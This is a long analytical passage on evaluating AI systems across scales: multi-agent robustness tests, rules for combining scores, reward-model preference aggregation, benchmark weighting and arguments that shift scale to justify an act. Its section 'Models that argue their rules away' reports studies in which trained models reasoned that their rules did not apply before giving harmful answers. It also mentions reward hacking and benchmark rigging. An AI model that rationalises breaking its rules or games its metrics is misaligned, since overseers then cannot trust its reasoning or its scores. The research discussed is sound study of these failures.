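An evaluator could begin with single agents, recording how a model responds as the number of peers and the split of opinion among them change. This takes fairly little computation and would show which questions are risky. The evaluator could then run whole groups of several sizes, starting from good, bad and evenly divided positions. The evaluator should report how many runs end badly as well as the average. If half the groups end up unanimous for A and half for B, the average looks like a balanced group, even though no group ended up balanced.

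To test resistance to manipulation, the evaluator would add stubborn agents, find out how many it takes to change the group's behavior, and then remove them to see whether the group recovers. The groups should also include different models, because De Marzo and colleagues and Flint and colleagues both built each group from copies of a single model. If agents can rewrite their instructions, the evaluator would need to repeat the tests after they do.

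The most informative way to test a working team of agents is to compare it with a single agent on the same task, using the roles and lines of communication the team will have in use. Srinivasan and colleagues also looked at the worst tenth of runs, which matters when a missed case can kill someone. The team should be judged by a result that people chose in advance, such as the share of sepsis cases caught, rather than by how far it departs from what the agents would have done alone, since that departure may be an improvement.

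The computation required will limit how much of this developers can do. Flint and colleagues could run groups of 10,000 because they used stored probabilities for the agents' answers. In a check on one model, these probabilities differed significantly from its actual answers in only 4 of 64 memory states, about as many as chance would produce. But this shortcut relies on the agents having only two permitted words and a five-round memory. Nobody can list every state of a team of agents writing software, so its developers have to run the team many times.

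## Writing an objective that must hold at several scales

A developer who has tested an assistant on single replies, on users over several weeks and on whole populations still has to combine the results into one decision. Suppose a company must choose among three policies for a writing assistant. P writes finished text at once, Q edits the user's draft, and R mostly asks questions and leaves the writing to the user. The company scores each policy from 0 to 1 on how much users like a single reply, how well they write after a month, and how good and varied all its users' writing is collectively.

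| | Reply | Month | Population | Equal mean | Worst score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.53 | 0.3 |
| Q | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| R | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.67 | 0.5 |

Someone who looks only at replies will choose P, someone who averages the three scores will choose R, and someone who wants the highest minimum score will choose Q. R's mean is only 0.017 higher than Q's, which is probably less than the measurement error in any of these scores, so the company couldn't rely on that difference even if it were sure the mean was the right rule.

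Minimum scores change the choice again. Suppose the company chooses the policy with the best reply score among those that meet a minimum population score. It will choose P if the minimum is 0.3, Q if it is 0.5, and R if it is 0.6, since only R qualifies. If the company also requires a score of at least 0.65 for the month, no policy qualifies, and it has to relax a requirement or build a better policy.

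### Putting the scores on a common footing

Taking the mean or the worst score treats 0.7 for a reply as equal to 0.7 for a population. A user's rating, a writing test and a measure of variety have no natural unit in common, so someone has to convert them to a common scale first. *TML-Bench* (2026), which compares AI agents on data science competitions with different metrics, gives the best model in each competition a 1 and the worst a 0, and places the others in between. Converting the company's scores in the same way changes its choice.

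| | Reply | Month | Population | Equal mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.33 |
| Q | 0.5 | 1 | 0.42 | 0.64 |
| R | 0 | 0.67 | 1 | 0.56 |

Q now has the highest mean. Suppose a colleague then proposes a fourth policy that scores 0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, worse than Q and R at every scale. Adding it widens the ranges for replies and months, which shrinks Q's advantages over R at those two scales. R's mean rises to 0.78 and Q's only to 0.72, so R wins. Anyone who wanted R could therefore make it win by adding the fourth policy to the list, even though nobody would release that policy.

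The company can prevent this by fixing the ends of each range in advance, for example by setting 0 to the result with no assistant and 1 to the result with a good human editor. Adding new policies then doesn't change the old scores. The choice of endpoints still matters, because a given difference counts for less on a wider range.

Another option is to use only the order of the policies at each scale. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) points out that averaging makes sense only if the size of a difference in scores is meaningful, which is not true of some criteria, such as how interpretable a model is. By order alone, Q beats each rival at two of the three scales. But this ignores that R's lead over Q for the population is much larger than Q's lead over R on either of the other scores. The economist Kenneth Arrow also proved that no rule based only on orderings can always meet a short list of reasonable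 conditions, one of which is that the ranking of Q and R should not depend on which other policies are being compared. *Beyond Arrow* notes that the proof requires a rule to handle every possible pattern of orderings, and that good rules can exist if the patterns that occur are limited enough.

Benchmark designers have not settled on one way to combine scores from different tests. HELM, a suite of language model tests, at first ranked models by mean win rate (the average share of rival models that a model beats) because its tests use different metrics. A 2025 version switched to the mean score, partly because a win rate depends on which rivals take part. However, *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) found that the plain mean was among the easiest rules to rig, since large gains on a few tasks can be enough to change the ranking. Mean win rate was typically the hardest to rig in both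 suites the paper studied.

Sometimes the rule for combining scores makes little difference, and this is easy to check. *FinTrace* (2026), a benchmark of how models use tools in financial tasks, re-ranked 13 models using the median instead of the mean, and again after dropping each of nine measures in turn. The order hardly changed, and the top three models stayed the same.

Converting scores also affects training. In GRPO, a common training method, a model writes several responses to one prompt, and a program adds up each response's rewards, subtracts the group's average and divides by the group's standard deviation. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) works through a case with two responses and two yes-or-no rewards. If one response gets neither reward and the other gets one, their converted scores are −0.71 and 0.71. If the other gets both, the converted scores are the same, so the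 model gets no extra credit for satisfying both aims.

Their alternative converts each reward separately and then adds the results, which gives 0.71 for one reward and 1.41 for two. A small model trained this way to use software tools averaged 32.8% accuracy instead of 30.2%, and followed the required format 80.7% of the time instead of 76.3%. However, separate conversion introduces its own distortion, because with graded rewards and two responses, a lead of 0.01 earns the same credit as a lead of 1.

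### What each rule assumes

Judging at one scale assumes that results at the other scales follow the same pattern or hardly matter. This is reasonable for a spelling corrector, where users want little beyond good individual corrections. It is also reasonable when someone else is responsible for the other scales and actually checks them. But when effects are delayed or shared, a developer can raise the score by moving the harm to a scale that nobody measures, as happened with users' quick approval of GPT-4o's responses.

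Using a weighted sum means assuming that a gain at one scale can make up for a loss at another at a fixed rate. If the company gives replies a weight below about 38% and splits the rest equally, policy R scores highest. Q scores highest between 38% and 58%, and P above 58%. Since each policy wins under some weights, winning is weak evidence for a policy if the company chose the weights after seeing the scores.

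Some good compromises never have the highest weighted sum, whatever the weights. Suppose Q were unavailable and the company had a policy that scored 0.55 at all three scales. Its worst score would be higher than the worst scores of P and R, but for every set of weights, either P or R would have a higher sum. *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (2025) describes this as a proven weakness of fixed weights and proposes adjusting the weights during training to reach more of the possible trade-offs.

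Weights can also fail to do what developers intend. Liu and colleagues trained a model to solve mathematics problems correctly and briefly. Brevity was much easier to learn, and in an early experiment the model maximised it within about 100 steps while its accuracy dropped. Cutting the weight on brevity from 1 to 0.5 hardly changed how often answers to problems from a hard competition ran too long, and only a weight of 0.25 made a clear difference. A system trained on a weighted sum tends to gain the easiest points first, so a weighted sum works best when the scores are about equally hard to raise or share a real unit such as money or minutes.

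Judging a policy by its worst score assumes that gains at other scales can't compensate for the weakest result. The company could let Q's reply score fall from 0.7 to 0.55 without penalty, since the population score would still be as low. Noise also lowers the worst score, and the effect grows with the number of scales. If a policy's true score is 0.6 everywhere and each measurement has a standard deviation of 0.1, its worst measured score will average about 0.52 with three scales and 0.45 with ten. A developer could therefore improve a policy's result by dropping the noisiest test. The worst score is a good guide when failure at any one scale would be a disaster and the company can measure every scale reliably, but it can rarely measure effects on a population that well.

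Maximising at one scale within limits at the others requires someone to decide what is good enough at those other scales. Improvement beyond a limit earns no credit, so developers have a reason to stop just past it. Limits suit harms that nobody should be allowed to accept in exchange for gains elsewhere. They can also prevent an easy aim from being pursued at the expense of a hard one. When Liu and colleagues gave the reward for brevity only if the answer was correct, their method's accuracy on the hard competition rose from 53.1% to 57.7%. The share of overlong answers also rose, from 0.2% to 12.3%, but remained far below the original model's 85.6%.

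A limit must also specify the scale at which it applies. Developers often train a chatbot to be as helpful as possible while keeping its average harm below a limit. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) counts any reply with a harm score above zero as unsafe. Two replies that score −10 and 5 average −2.5, so the chatbot meets the limit even though one reply is unsafe. Peng and colleagues call this safety compensation. In one of their experiments, a model began below the average limit with nearly half its replies unsafe, and training against the average brought no further improvement. Training that penalised each unsafe reply, with no credit for very safe ones, reduced the number of unsafe replies.

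*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) argues that enforcing a limit on every reply makes training brittle because the worst violation drives it. Its own method applies a penalty only when the average is too high, so it would not penalise the two replies above. Peng and colleagues avoid some of the brittleness because their penalty averages the violations instead of following only the largest. If one unsafe reply can seriously hurt someone, a limit on the average is unsuitable.

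The company could also report all three scores and let people choose. No policy in the example is worse than another at every scale, so they would have to consider all of them. This approach assumes that the people choosing understand the scores, have time to weigh them and have the authority to decide. Whoever prepares the report can steer them by choosing which policies to show and which scores to put first. Reporting all the scores suits a decision about what to release, where there are a few options and a lot at stake. It cannot replace the other rules in training, where a program has to compare millions of responses and pick the better one each time.

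### Pooling people who disagree

Each score in the example also combines many people's judgments. A reward model trained on users' choices typically pools comparisons from people who want different things, with no record of who made which. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) calls such missing information hidden context. It could be the rater's income, or whether the rater was told to judge helpfulness or harmlessness. The paper proves that a reward model trained without this information ranks responses by the Borda count, a voting rule that here scores each response by the share of comparisons it wins, averaged over all its rivals.

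The result follows from how training sets the scores. At the best fit, the reward model's predicted win rate for each response, averaged over its rivals, equals its real average win rate. A higher score always means a higher predicted win rate, so the response with the higher real win rate must have the higher score. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) traces the underlying equation to a 1929 paper on tournaments by the mathematician Ernst Zermelo.

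Suppose 100 people compare three replies from the writing assistant: a short reply A, a long reply B, and C, a slightly clumsier copy of B. Sixty people rank them A, B, C from best to worst, and the other 40 rank them B, C, A.

| | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

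The reward model gives B the highest score, although most people prefer A to B. Without C, A would win. Halpern and colleagues point out that near-copies like C are common because developers generate the candidate replies with language models, which often produce many versions of one answer. They describe a correction that gives less weight to replies that closely resemble many others, but it depends on how developers measure similarity.

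Raters can exploit the rule too. If the 60 people who like A pretend to prefer C to B, B's average falls to 40% and A ranks first. Developers can also change the rule accidentally. Many replace the votes on each pair with the majority's choice before training, which ranks replies by how many majority contests they win. A would then rank first because it wins both of its contests. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) concludes more generally that every method of learning from preferences contains a rule for collective decisions.

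The proof assumes unlimited comparisons and a reward model that can give each reply any score, independently of the others. In real reward models, changing the score of one reply also changes the scores of others. Halpern and colleagues report a theorem that, for some sets of replies and raters, a simple reward model with this restriction will rank one reply below another that every rater likes less. The Borda count therefore shows how reward models tend to rank replies, but it doesn't describe every reward model in use.

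Counting majorities would not protect a minority with a lot at stake either. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of an assistant that advises high school students on applying to college. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US grant for students from low-income families. Suppose including this information makes a reply 1 point less useful to each of these users but 10 points more useful to each of the 20% who need it. Average usefulness would rise by 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2 points. But 80% of comparisons favour leaving the information out, so a reward model that fits them will score the reply without it about 1.4 points higher. The comparisons and scores would be the same if the information were worth 1,000 points to each student who needs it.

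Pooled comparisons don't record how strongly people hold their preferences, which is sometimes useful. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be quite dangerous, and a rule that counted intensity would reward users for exaggerating. But with pooled comparisons, developers can't tell a poor student who needs a grant from a user who merely likes to complain.

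Siththaranjan and colleagues' remedy is to have the reward model predict a range of scores for each reply, which is wide where raters seem to disagree. They tested it on a mixture of comparisons, half judged for helpfulness and half for harmlessness. An ordinary reward model preferred the harmful reply for 25.1% of prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving one. With one version of the new method, scoring each reply near the bottom of its range cut this to 13.4%, while accuracy in judging helpfulness fell only from 68.2% to 66.2%. The improvement depended on this pessimistic scoring. Without it, the new model preferred the harmful reply for 32.1% of the prompts, more often than the ordinary model did.

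Another remedy, Nash learning, drops the single score. It looks for a policy, possibly a random mixture of replies, that wins on average at least half of its comparisons against any other policy. In the example with three replies, it would choose A whether or not C was included, although Halpern and colleagues note that near-copies can still affect the result in other cases.

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) measures how far such methods can fall short of the policy that is best for users on average. Distortion is the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average usefulness to the average usefulness the method delivers. It depends on β, which measures how closely people's choices follow usefulness. When β is large, Nash learning has a distortion of about β/2, the lowest any method can guarantee from one comparison per person if everyone gets the same policy.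 Standard training has a distortion of at least about β, and its distortion can be far higher when developers also keep the model close to its starting point.

Suppose usefulness runs from 0 to 1 and β is 5, so that people choose a perfect reply over a useless one 99% of the time. The exact formula for Nash learning's limit is

(β/2) × (e^β + 1)/(e^β − 1),

which is about 2.5. Users could therefore get as little as 39% of the average usefulness that was possible. This is a worst case, and most sets of preferences will be kinder. But Nash learning would still leave out the Pell Grant, because most users prefer the reply without it.

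Developers need more than one comparison from each person, because a single comparison cannot distinguish a population that doesn't care from one that is evenly split between strong opposing views. Both give 50%. If developers ask each person about the same pair twice, the indifferent people will often contradict themselves and the committed ones rarely will. Halpern and colleagues report that two comparisons per person are enough, under fairly mild conditions, to work out which types of people make up the population. Developers could then optimise for whatever they consider fair, including policies that avoid leaving anyone badly off.

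An alternative to giving everyone the same policy is to adjust replies to the groups each user belongs to. In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) developed a method that does this and guarantees a limit on distortion for every named group at once, even when groups overlap. If nearly all members of a group share a favourite reply, the group's distortion approaches 1, which means almost no loss. They tested the method on people's ratings of four coffees, using one simulated comparison per person for training. The worst-served group had an average distortion of 1.08, which means it got about 93% of what its best single choice would have given. Under Nash learning, the worst-served group's average distortion was 1.28, or about 78%.

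If low-income students were a named group, an assistant trained this way could tell them about the grant without mentioning it to everyone else. The assistant would need to know which users belonged to the group, and developers would have to think of the group beforehand, which is also a difficulty in auditing subgroups. Small groups need proportionately more data overall. Personalised replies also don't address the effects users have on one another. Even if each group of writers gets the style it likes best, the writing within each group could still become more uniform.

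### Weighting the questions in a benchmark

Benchmarks combine items in a similar way, and labs train their models to raise the total. Haupt, Hartenstein and colleagues (2026), in *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance*, ask how much each item should count when labs do this. In their model, a designer announces the weights and a lab then decides where to spend its effort. The lab dislikes risk, so it is reluctant to put effort into items whose results depend heavily on luck.

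For a single item, let w be its value to society, x how much it improves for a given effort, s its noise and r the lab's dislike of risk. If the designer gives it a weight of v, the lab improves it by xv. Society gains wxv, but effort costs ½xv² and risk costs ½rsv². The difference is largest when

v = wx/(x + rs).

An item with no noise should count for exactly its value. An item should count for less the noisier it is or the harder it is to improve. Here are three invented items for the writing assistant, with r set to 1 and no overlap between the efforts that improve them.

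| | Value | Improvability | Noise | Best weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrects grammar | 0.3 | 4 | 1 | 0.24 |
| Keeps the writer's argument intact | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Makes the user a better writer in a month | 1 | 1 | 4 | 0.20 |

The effect on the user's writing is more than three times as valuable as correct grammar, yet it gets less weight because it is so hard to measure. Slow and widespread effects are usually the noisiest, so a company that followed the formula mechanically would tend to neglect them. It would do better to measure them more precisely. A larger trial that reduced the noise from 4 to 1 would raise the weight of the effect on writing to 0.50.

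The formula also applies only to setting incentives. A hospital choosing which model to buy today has no reason to care how easily a lab could improve each item. An item that nobody yet knows how to improve can still be worth reporting as a warning, even if it earns no points.

Haupt and colleagues estimated the three ingredients for a collection of standard test questions. They based value on a survey that asked 1,500 workers where they wanted help from AI. Only 6% of the weight linking questions to work activities fell on activities where workers welcomed both automation and assistance. In a sample of 317 questions, each of the 52 mathematics questions scored lower than at least one general-knowledge question on both measures of value. Additional training on example answers was the cheapest way to improve performance on about half the questions, while further pretraining, the initial training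 on huge amounts of text, was cheapest for only 14%. Weighting all questions equally could therefore steer labs towards skills that models can learn from examples. Questions with wrong answers written to fool weak models were unusually noisy.

These results are more a demonstration than a recommendation. Haupt and colleagues did not calculate final weights, and they estimated cost and noise on models far smaller than current ones. They used a language model to identify the work activities each question involved. The low ranking of mathematics depends on surveying workers, and the survey leaves out students, scientists, consumers and the long-term benefits of new discoveries. Haupt and colleagues state that choosing whose welfare to count is a normative decision.

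### Who chooses the rule

LaCroix (2026) argues in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* that we should ask whether a system is aligned enough, for whom, and at what cost, rather than simply whether it is aligned. LaCroix identifies three sources of misalignment: objectives that miss what people want, people's lack of information about the system, and conflicts among the people it affects. Fixing one does not fix the others. For example, software that predicts crime may use arrest records, which partly measure where police have been. The residents it affects usually can't inspect it, and their interests may differ from those of the company selling it.

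For the writing assistant, policy P may be aligned enough for someone with a letter due tonight, while hurting that person's writing and burdening everyone who has to read a thousand similar letters. R serves those readers much better but may fail the person with the deadline. In the example, moving the threshold for "enough" from 0.5 to 0.6 changed the choice.

LaCroix also argues that for complex aims it is impossible in principle to measure how misaligned a system is, because anyone who could measure the gap between a proxy and the true aim could use that measurement to build a better proxy. This seems too strong. A second, independent measure can show that a proxy has failed even if it is imperfect. For example, shoppers' regret about what they bought showed that their earlier praise for a chatbot was a poor proxy. LaCroix's claim that any test involves deciding which errors matter, and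 to whom, is more convincing.

The strongest objection to all these rules is that choosing among them is itself a value judgement. No calculation can prove that the company should prefer the highest mean score to the highest minimum score. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) accepts this and observes that equal weights, protection of the worst-off and choice by users express different priorities. It asks researchers to report what limits they impose, who sets them and whether those limits silence some groups more than others. It also suggests that when the stakes are high, the people affected or an accountable institution may need to take part in the choice. This at least gives critics something specific to challenge. Declining to choose a rule isn't neutral either, because averaging whatever data exist is also a rule.

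Some philosophers reply that people who disagree about values may still agree on a fair procedure for deciding. LaCroix answers that a fair procedure can settle who has authority but cannot make a bad proxy accurate or an opaque system understandable, and that people with more expertise and power will have more influence over any real procedure. *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) warns that a negotiation among people with harmful values may endorse those values. It proposes fixing a set of minimum commitments before any negotiation, and acknowledges that this would rule out many preferences people hold. But someone has to choose those commitments, so the proposal still requires a value judgement, only at an earlier stage.

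The objection is also weaker than it may seem. A company that promises never to leave any group of users badly off makes a mistake by its own standards if it then ranks its policies by the mean. It can commit to a rule before seeing the scores, which makes it harder to pick a rule that justifies the policy it already wanted. It can also check how many defensible rules lead to the same choice. On the original scores, P wins only if replies get most of the weight or the population's minimum is very low, so people with different values could agree to reject it. To choose between Q and R, they would have to decide whether a gain of 0.35 for the population is worth a loss of 0.2 on each reply and 0.1 over the month, and the users who bear that loss should have a say.

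## Arguments that change the scale to justify an act

The company with three writing assistants could also decide first to release P, which writes finished text at once, and then look for a scale at which P comes out best. It could cite ratings of single replies, or predict that P will make the world so much richer in a century that a month of worse writing hardly matters. Either step is a scale shift, a move in an argument from judging an act at one scale to judging it at a larger or smaller one. Scale shifts are often necessary, since nobody can discover a global loss of bird species by counting at one site. But they also make it easy to rationalise, which means to build a justification for a conclusion reached on other grounds.

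### Moving up to the far future

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, wrote an essay in November 2025 about styles of argument that people can use to support almost anything they have already decided. He compared these styles to unfalsifiable scientific theories. An argument style that can justify anything gives no real support to any particular conclusion, just as a theory that fits every possible observation makes no predictions.

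Suppose a manager can make a persuasive case for 90% of good projects and 80% of bad ones. If half of all projects are good, hearing a persuasive case raises the chance that a project is good only from 50% to 53%. If the manager could make such a case for just 10% of bad projects, the chance would rise to 90%. So a listener needs to know how often people can make the same kind of argument for bad conclusions, as well as how convincing it sounds.

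Buterin thinks appeals to the far future are easy to abuse because no feedback arrives in time. Someone who promises benefits in 500 years will never have to explain a failure to deliver them, unlike an engineer who promises to open a bridge next year and misses the date.

One of Buterin's examples involves small changes in economic growth over 500 years. The table shows future wealth as a multiple of what it would have been without the change.

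| Years | Half a point more growth a year | Half a point less growth a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| 50 | 1.28 | 0.78 |
| 100 | 1.65 | 0.61 |
| 500 | 12.1 | 0.08 |

If a policy adds half a percentage point to annual growth, people after 500 years have about 12 times the wealth they would otherwise have had, which could outweigh almost any cost today. But if the same policy slows growth by half a point, they have only about 8% of that wealth. A longer horizon magnifies the effect but provides no evidence about its direction, so the verdict depends on whether the speaker assumed the policy would raise or lower growth.

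Nobody could check the policy's assumed effect on growth in time. Suppose annual growth varies with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. Even if economists knew exactly how fast the economy would have grown without the policy, they would need about 64 years of data before an effect of half a percentage point was twice its standard error. They don't know that, so they would need even longer.

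The rule for combining possible futures can also change whether a policy seems justified. If the policy is equally likely to raise or lower annual growth by half a percentage point, average wealth after 500 years is about six times what it would have been without the policy, because the possible gain is so much larger than the possible loss. Judged by that average, the policy is worth adopting whenever the chance of a gain is above about 8%. Yet even with equal odds, there is a 50% chance of losing 92% of future wealth. Someone could therefore defend a reckless policy by choosing a long horizon and judging outcomes by the mean.

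People can also move to a larger scale to make an effect look small. The philosopher Jonathan Glover called this a size illusion in a 1975 paper, according to Pomona College's lecture notes *Making No Difference* (2021). A person may be right that one donation will make no significant difference to a famine, but then wrongly conclude that it will make no significant difference to anyone, even though it makes a great difference to a person whose life it saves.

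### Moving down to a single bean

Glover's best-known example goes in the other direction. A hundred bandits raid a village where a hundred people are each about to eat a hundred baked beans. In the first raid, each bandit eats one villager's lunch. In the second, each bandit takes one bean from every plate, and the villagers go just as hungry as they did the first time. But because nobody can notice the loss of a single bean, the bandits leave "pleased to have done no harm", in Glover's words as quoted in Futility Closet's *Bean Counting* (2013).

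The bandits assess the loss from each plate separately, round it down to zero, and only then add up the losses. Their total is therefore zero, even though a hundred single beans make up a whole lunch. Under Glover's Principle of Divisibility, each act counts as a fraction of the whole harm rather than as nothing, so each bandit is responsible for a hundred beans in both raids.

Parfit (1984) argued in *Reasons and Persons* that people should ask whether their own act will harm others, and also whether it belongs to a set of acts that will together harm them. He imagined a thousand torturers who each press a button that slightly increases the pain of each of a thousand victims. No victim can feel the difference one torturer makes, but when all the torturers have pressed their buttons, every victim is in severe pain.

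In Parfit's everyday version, a commuter who drives instead of taking the bus might delay a thousand other people by two seconds each, which most people would ignore. The delays total 33 minutes, much more than the driver saves. Parfit thought that common-sense morality works best in small communities, where anyone who does great harm must noticeably hurt some particular person. A chatbot developer can waste two seconds a day for each of a million users, which adds up to 23 days of lost time every day, without giving anyone grounds for a serious complaint.

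Parfit later withdrew part of this reply in *What We Together Do* (1988), an unfinished draft, arguing that we never need to appeal to sets of acts because the total effect of each single act is enough. Suppose a torturer's nephew presses the button once when the machines are already halfway up. The victims suffer the same increase whether other torturers or a flash of lightning raised the machines to that level, so the existence of a group should not affect how we judge his act. The set is also hard to define without first working out whose acts have real effects, and anyone who knows that can judge those acts directly.

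Both versions widen the extent of the judgement to everyone the act affects. The earlier one also merges many people's acts into a single unit, which makes it less clear what any one person should do. Parfit later made the more practical suggestion that when an act spreads small harms over many people, we should imagine the whole harm falling on one person. The driver would imagine taking 33 minutes from a single stranger.

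Some acts really do make no difference. If volunteers are filling a cart with water for wounded soldiers and the cart is already full, another pint overflows. In other cases, most acts change nothing but a few change a lot. *Do I Make a Difference?* (Kagan, 2011) describes a butcher who orders 25 more chickens after every 25 he sells. A customer who doesn't know the count has a 1 in 25 chance of triggering an order for 25 chickens, so the expected effect of buying one chicken is one more chicken ordered.

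More generally, suppose that one of n acts triggers a harm B, that nobody knows which one, and that the acts bring a total gain of g. Each act then has an expected harm of B/n and a gain of g/n, so if the harm is greater than the gain for the group, the expected harm is also greater than the gain for each act. Any one act probably won't trigger the harm, but that doesn't excuse the act.

This reasoning does not cover harms that build up without a trigger. Kagan doubts that pain can get worse by an amount the sufferer cannot notice, since what matters about pain is how it feels. Parfit replies that if one extra pint shared among the wounded did not ease a man's thirst at all, hundreds of extra pints would not ease it either, which is absurd. Shrader-Frechette (1987), in *Parfit and Mistakes in Moral Mathematics*, objects that if people can be mistaken about their own pain, we have no reliable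 basis for comparing one step with the next.

Shrader-Frechette agrees with Parfit that such acts can be wrong, but prefers to count the risk they add. On this view, an exposure that raises someone's chance of cancer is a harm even if it causes no pain and nobody can trace a particular tumour to it. If a government is responsible only for sets of acts, it can claim that the other acts never happened. About 400,000 US servicemen were exposed to fallout from nuclear tests between 1951 and 1962. The government maintained that the hundreds of similar exposures needed to cause noticeable harm had not occurred, and by the time Shrader-Frechette wrote, courts had awarded benefits to only ten men.

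A Michigan court faced a similar problem with the drug diethylstilbestrol. Victims could not show which manufacturer had made the pills that harmed them, so the court divided liability among the manufacturers by market share. This is close to Glover's principle, and it works well for compensation but is less reliable for deciding what to do next. Kagan gives the example of five people who save 25 lives when four of them would have been enough. If each is credited with five lives, the fifth should stay, even if that person could have left to save someone else.

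### Models that argue their rules away

There is some evidence that AI models rationalise. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, trained models to follow a written set of rules and then rewarded them for breaking one. Before 92% of their harmful answers, these models reasoned that the rules did not apply, compared with 34% for a model that had not learned the rules. Howe and Carroll (2025), in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, found that whether models had been trained to prefer earlier or later payoffs, they produced strained justifications when told to prefer the opposite.

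Neither study measured scale shifts directly, and both used fairly small models in artificial conditions. Still, they suggest that a model's fluent argument for a longer or shorter horizon is weak evidence that the model reached its decision by considering the horizon.

### When a larger scale is the right one

Refusing to change scale would be no safer. Parfit describes fishermen on a large lake who each gain by catching as much as they can, while reducing everyone else's catch by a trivial amount. After a few seasons, there are too few fish for them to feed their children. Someone who judged one boat over one season would see only a bigger catch. The case against overfishing depends on the effects across the whole lake over several years. Similarly, the case for training chatbots with longer horizons depends on harms that a first rating misses.

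The question "What if everyone did that?" also shifts the scale, from one act to thousands like it. It usually restrains people instead of excusing them, because it stops them from treating themselves as an exception. For example, a driver who wants to save money by not repairing the device that cleans the car's exhaust has to picture the air in a city where nobody repairs theirs.

But answering the question requires a description of the act, and Glover doubted that there was a clear way to choose one. A lie might be described simply as a lie, as a lie to protect one's privacy, or as a lie to prevent a murder, and the results would be different if everyone told each kind of lie. Someone who wants an excuse can keep adding details to the description until hardly anyone else could do "the same thing".

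In the 1988 draft, Parfit added that it can be disastrous to ignore what other people will actually do. Suppose two strangers could free a child from a burning building, but only by lifting a beam together. If both went in, they would save the child. If only one goes in, the child still dies and the rescuer may die too. Thinking about what everyone should do helps them plan, but each still has to find out whether the other is coming.

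### Five questions about a scale shift

Both good and bad arguments change the scale. For a good one, suppose a town council starts a measles vaccination programme that causes sore arms today, because the council expects it to prevent outbreaks over the next five years. For a bad one, suppose an AI company wants to skip a three-month safety test. It says that releasing its model will raise economic growth by half a percentage point a year for 500 years, and that a short test is trivial by comparison.

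A choice of scale is more credible when people make it before they know the verdict. The council announced at the start that it would count measles cases across the town for five years. The company had planned to release the model only if it passed the test, and began talking about 500 years when the test threatened its launch date. Committing to a scale in advance, like choosing the groups in a fairness audit before seeing the results, makes it harder to pick whichever option gives the preferred answer.

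This question can be too strict, because people sometimes discover the relevant scale late. A doctor who notices an unexpected side effect after two years should not ignore it just because the trial was meant to last six months. But the doctor should then also follow patients on the other treatments for two years, including any the doctor favours.

One test of such an argument is whether anyone can check its claim in time to change course. The council can look at the number of cases each year and stop if the vaccine isn't working. The company's claim about growth would take generations to test. Some legitimate plans also take too long to test directly. Engineers who bury nuclear waste can't wait thousands of years to see whether it leaks, but they can measure how fast the containers corrode and stop if the rate is higher than they predicted. The company could likewise predict what its model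 will achieve in two years, and its willingness to do so would be some evidence of how seriously it takes its own argument.

An argument that changes the scale should count harms as well as benefits on the new scale. The council does this by counting sore arms and rare serious reactions among all the children it vaccinates, along with the illness it prevents. The company counts 500 years of benefits from its model but only three months of possible harm. It also treats the whole benefit as depending on skipping the test, when the test would only postpone the extra growth by three months.

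Delaying half a percentage point of extra growth by three months lowers wealth at the end of the 500 years by about 0.12%. A 1% chance that an untested fault would wipe out the extra growth lowers expected wealth by about 0.9%. So even if the company is right about growth, over its own 500-year horizon it should run the test if the test would reduce the chance of such a failure by more than about 0.14 percentage points.

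Asking the same question reveals the flaw in the bandits' reasoning. Each bandit adds up the benefit over a hundred plates, which comes to a full lunch, but considers the harm one plate at a time.

One test is whether the verdict holds at nearby scales. The council's programme should also look good after four or six years, and in the surrounding county. The company's argument passes this test, since it works as well over 400 or 600 years as over 500. The test is more useful for detecting a different abuse, choosing a scale for its result. If a chatbot improves users' mood after exactly three weeks but not after two or four, a developer who reports only the third week probably chose it for that reason.

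A sharp change between neighbouring scales can still be real if something causes it. Measles may still spread freely in a town where 60% of people are vaccinated, but vaccinating about 95% can stop outbreaks. The council could then give a good reason for judging the programme by the whole town instead of one street at a time.

Does the change of scale loosen a rule for the person arguing? The councillors vaccinate their own children under the same programme, but the company would exempt itself from its own safety test and earn money sooner. A self-serving argument can still be correct. For example, an ambulance driver is usually right to ask to exceed the speed limit, and would presumably let other ambulance drivers do the same. The company should say whether it would want its competitors to skip their tests for the same reason.

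Arguments for restraint can be self-serving too. An established company may call for slow and expensive tests because it can afford them and a new rival cannot. So it is worth asking who gains from the new scale even when the conclusion sounds cautious.

None of these questions settles the matter alone, and anyone who knows them can prepare an argument to satisfy them. The company in the example does badly on all but one. That is a good reason to have someone outside the company review its decision, but it doesn't prove that the model would be harmful.

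### Fixed rules and what they cost

Another safeguard is to fix some rules in advance and refuse to reconsider them whenever someone produces a clever argument. Buterin recommends this, along with avoiding incentives that distort one's reasoning. He suggests that people who want to work on AI safety not join a company that speeds up progress towards fully autonomous frontier AI.

A careful engineer might reply that the company will go ahead anyway and would be less safe without careful engineers. That could be true, but the engineer would have a financial reason to believe it, and it is hard to check what the company would have done without them. Whether a rule against joining does more good than harm depends on how many engineers make the company safer and how many only think they do, and nobody has measured either number.

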